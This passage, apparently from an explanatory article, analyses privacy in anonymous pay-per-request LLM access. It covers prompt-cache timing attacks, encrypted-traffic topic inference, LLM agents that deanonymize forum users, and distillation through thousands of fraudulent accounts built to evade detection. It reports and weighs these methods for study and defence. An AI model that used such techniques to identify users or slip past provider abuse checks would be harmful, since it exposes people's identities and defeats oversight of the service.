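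Crapis replied with the sealed running total of refunds, which works without fixed lengths. But the server still calculates each refund, which reveals the length of each answer to it. Flat prices don't hide the length from the machine that runs the model either. To hide it, the machine would have to keep computing up to the limit every time, which uses extra GPU time. Without this padding, flat prices help mainly when one company sells the credits and another runs the model.

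Even with padding, users can hide only among people who choose the same classes at about the same time. Suppose 400 people each send one request between three and four in the morning:

| Prompt, up to | Answer up to 256 | Up to 512 | Up to 1,024 | Up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 120 | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| 4,000 tokens | 40 | 28 | 14 | 6 |
| 16,000 tokens | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 64,000 tokens | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

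Each combination has 25 people on average, but the groups are uneven. Somebody with a short question is one of 120, while somebody who submits a long document and wants a long answer is one of two. If only 100 people were using the service, anybody in that second group would probably be alone. Of the 400 users, 34 share their combination with fewer than nine others. Putting everyone in the largest classes would create a single group of 400, but a user who wanted 200 tokens would pay for 2,048.

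Each return to the service shrinks the group of possible users further. Suppose the host receives questions about the same unusual lawsuit at the same hour on three nights, and an internet provider tells it who was connected. On the first night, 20 people fit. If each of the other 19 has a 10 per cent chance of fitting on each later night, about two of them remain after the second night. After the third, the expected number is 0.2, so the host can be fairly sure who is asking.

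### Response times and shared caches

Many servers cache the processed beginnings of recent prompts. When a new prompt starts with the same words, the server reuses that work and the first token arrives sooner. Another customer can exploit this by sending a guess, such as the opening of a confidential memo, and timing the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text.

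OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists this weakness in vLLM as CVE-2025-46570. Its entry, *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, reports tests with a compressed Llama 2 model of 70 billion weights, scored by the chance that a randomly chosen correct guess gets a faster reply than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the timing is useless. The score was 0.571 with one matching token and 0.99 with eight.

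The forum participant quoted the 0.99 correctly, but the testers had set the cache to compare prompts in pieces of only two tokens, which lets an attacker guess a prompt two tokens at a time. With larger pieces, the attacker has to get more text right at once. OSV rates the flaw low in severity, and vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.9.0.

A fast reply shows that somebody has already sent the cached text but not who, so it identifies a user only if the text itself does. The host doesn't need to time replies, since its own software records which prompts matched the cache. A separate cache for each customer would stop other customers from probing, but the host would have to tell customers apart. The host could instead use a new random label for each conversation, but it would then lose the savings from caching instructions that many users share.

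Timing can also link a user's purchase of credits to their spending. If only one person has bought credits in the past hour and a new token appears a minute later, the host can guess whose it is. To avoid this, users would have to buy credits well before they need them.

### Network addresses and traffic

The host also sees the network address a request comes from, which can point to a household or an office. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, describe a growing number of relay companies, whose customers buy credits, sometimes anonymously. The relay forwards each prompt without the address, but it sees both itself, and customers have no proof that it handles them properly. Tor avoids depending on a single company, but it is slower.

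A relay doesn't stop the user's internet provider from watching the user's end of the connection. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets, and most services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) studied what packet size and timing reveal, testing 28 models from several companies.

Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted packets alone. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of these conversations without a false alarm, even if only 1 conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

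The test was too small to establish that last part, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about it. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 unrelated conversations, it would find one real case for every five mistakes, so only one alarm in six would be right. A test with 11,716 unrelated questions could easily miss such a small error rate.

They also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, scoring recognition on a scale where 100 per cent is perfect and about 50 per cent is guessing. Adding random text to each piece lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8, though this defence worked much better on most other models. Mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their answers.

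An internet provider that recognises the topic of a prompt still doesn't have the text. If it cooperates with the host, the two can compare their records and match a name to the prompt. The 96 per cent success rate that the forum participant cited for this kind of matching comes from *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018), which trained a neural network to match traffic entering Tor with traffic leaving it, using about 900 packets from each connection. An older method reached 4 per cent with the same data.

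Nasr and colleagues built a system to match traffic seen at the two ends of a connection. With 300 packets, it found 80 per cent of true matches and wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 others. Among 10,000 simultaneous connections, that would leave about ten false candidates beside the true one, which the observer could narrow down by waiting for the user's next visit. The result applies only to an observer who sees both ends, so it doesn't show that a host on its own can tell that two requests come from the same user.

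### Style, content and old conversations

Several forum participants thought that prompts would identify users whatever the payment system did. A defender of the scheme agreed that this was a real problem but considered it a separate one, arguing that people accept encrypted websites even though browsers can be recognised in other ways. The defender cited *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026), in which Zhang and Zhang gave a language model an anonymous review of a scientific paper and asked it to find other reviews by the same person among tens of thousands.

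The software first picks the 2,000 reviews most similar to a given review. The language model then compares them in groups of ten and keeps two from each group until at most 20 remain. In 7 of 25 cases (28 per cent), at least one of the top five was by the same reviewer, and in 11 (44 per cent) at least one of the top 20 was. That is far better than chance, but the sample is small. The method also links one anonymous text to another without naming the author.

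A model with web access can sometimes identify an anonymous user from their writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written. It correctly identified 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, at a cost of 1 to 4 dollars per profile. These people hadn't been trying to hide, so most anonymous users should be harder to identify.

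Lermen and colleagues also used partly redacted interviews in which scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, as far as the team could verify by hand. A scientist who discusses unpublished work with a language model reveals similar clues.

A provider may not need the web to identify users, because many already have an account with a saved history. Pham and colleagues tested this for users who switch to an anonymous service. They took real conversations whose authors they could tell apart, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous and tried to match it to the earlier ones. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. The software then matched each anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the closest earlier one, or to nobody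 if none was close enough.

Software recognised 50 to 75 per cent of programmers who used coding agents, even after researchers removed usernames, project names, file paths and links. They had set it to wrongly name at most 10 per cent of the users who had no history. The test included only about 30 programmers with a history. Among 500 to 1,500 users of an ordinary chatbot, the software recognised up to 10 per cent. Random guessing recognised at most 5 per cent of the programmers and 1 per cent of the chatbot users.

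A user counts as recognised if the software correctly links any one of their conversations to them, so every new conversation adds to the risk. But the provider can't be sure whom it has recognised. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot anonymously and half have an old account. The software would correctly name about 50 of them and wrongly name about 50 of the others, so at most half of its matches would be right. Such matches are weak evidence for a court but may be good enough for advertising.

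Matching against older histories was less accurate but still better than guessing. The software could also group anonymous conversations by author without any history, though with many mistakes. Users who have never had an account have no saved conversations to compare, but they can't prevent this grouping.

### Hiding the prompt

Pham and colleagues tried rewriting the prompts with two programs, one that puts everything into the same formal style and another that replaces names with placeholders and removes quirks such as emoji. Neither made much difference to how many users the software recognised, probably because the subject matter stayed the same. They also added text that misleads the embedding model, which made it harder to group anonymous conversations but not to match them to old accounts, and a provider could learn to spot the added text.

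*LLM-Redactor* (2026) measured how much sensitive text gets through such filters, using invented prompts. In the best combination it tested, a small model on the user's computer answers the easy requests, and software removes names from the rest and rephrases them before sending them on. Only 0.6 per cent of the personal details in ordinary documents got through, but the share was 31.3 per cent for company code and 43.6 per cent for passages that identify somebody without naming them, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. Users can't easily filter their own prompts. *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) surveyed 240 Americans and found that they did only a little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a text.

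Protected hardware does more to prevent identification through content, because a host that can't read the prompt can't study its style. Huang and colleagues' Talaria hides both prompts and answers from the host but doesn't cover side channels such as timing. Of the eight methods that *LLM-Redactor* compares, only running the model locally prevents identification through response times.

Running everything locally is expensive or limits the user to weaker models. One forum participant estimated that the hardware for a leading model costs around 50,000 dollars. In the *LLM-Redactor* tests, the software classified a small local model as sufficient for 94 per cent of requests about personal documents but only 38 per cent of requests about code. The tests didn't measure how good the answers were.

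### Why providers want to link requests

Providers look for connections between requests to catch fraud and banned uses, and to stop competitors from copying a model by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but a competitor can do the same without permission. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so sealing them in protected hardware doesn't prevent it.

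According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Companies that resell access supplied the accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls. It published its conclusions without the underlying records.

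The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy honest customer might need. Many prompts also looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Its investigators connected accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other details of the requests. Anonymous credits and relays would remove most of these clues.

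If the provider can read the prompts, it could still notice thousands of similar ones and refuse to answer more like them. The grouping software that threatens honest users' anonymity would help with this. If protected hardware hides the prompts, the sealed program would have to do the checking.

Providers have begun to check who their customers are. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic started requiring a government identity document and a live selfie from some Claude users in April 2026. According to TechRadar, Anthropic told users that the checks help it prevent abuse and meet its legal obligations. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

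Anthropic's age checks reveal less. Another outside company, Yoti, examines the document or selfie, deletes it, and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

### A stake that the provider can burn but not keep

Crapis and Buterin propose to punish misuse without identifying the user. Besides the deposit that pays for requests, the user puts down a second sum, the policy stake. If a request breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon, the provider can have the smart contract destroy the stake by sending it to an address from which nobody can withdraw it. The provider therefore doesn't profit from false accusations. The contract publishes the nullifier of the offending request, and outsiders can see how often a provider destroys stakes.

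Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract would identify whose stake to burn, since the nullifier doesn't show whose deposit paid for the request. One solution might be to make users prove, before they get their stake back, that none of their nullifiers is on the list of burned ones. They could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, without revealing the nullifiers.

Honest users could also lose their stakes by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 1 request in 10,000, a user who makes 500 requests has a 4.9 per cent chance of losing the stake. For a 100-dollar stake, the average loss is nearly 5 dollars. The provider neither gains nor loses money from the error, so it has little reason to improve the filter. Appealing would probably mean giving up anonymity. Outsiders can't judge whether a burn was fair without seeing the prompt, and publishing the prompt might identify its author. Crapis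 and Buterin let the provider post a hash or a reason instead, or no evidence at all.

Organised groups could treat the stakes as a business expense. Suppose a company that wants to copy a model opens 24,000 deposits with a stake of 100 dollars each, and the provider burns 1 per cent of them. The company loses 24,000 dollars, or 0.15 cents for each of 16 million exchanges, and gets the rest of its 2.4 million dollars back. A higher stake would increase the loss, but it would also shut out ordinary users. Before burning any stake, the provider would have to decide which requests to punish, which is difficult when each one looks harmless by itself.

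One forum participant objected that OpenAI could never adopt such a system because of rules against money laundering, which can require businesses to verify their customers. Another asked about the W-9, a US tax form, and got no answer. People and companies use this form to give their taxpayer number to whoever pays them, so a seller of credits would rarely need one from its customers. Sales tax could be a bigger problem, because the rate often depends on where the customer lives.

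Much of this could be settled when the user buys the credits. A provider can check a buyer's identity and address without being able to recognise the credits later. But it would not know if the buyer resold them, and the networks that Anthropic describes were resellers.

Limiting how many requests each verified person can make might deter large-scale copying better than stakes. An outside company could check identity documents and issue one anonymous credential per person, and a scheme like STAR could enforce a daily limit without linking the requests. At 100 requests a day, collecting 16 million exchanges in 100 days would take 1,600 people. A company could still pay that many people to take part. The limit would also stop an honest programmer whose coding agent sends several hundred requests in an afternoon.
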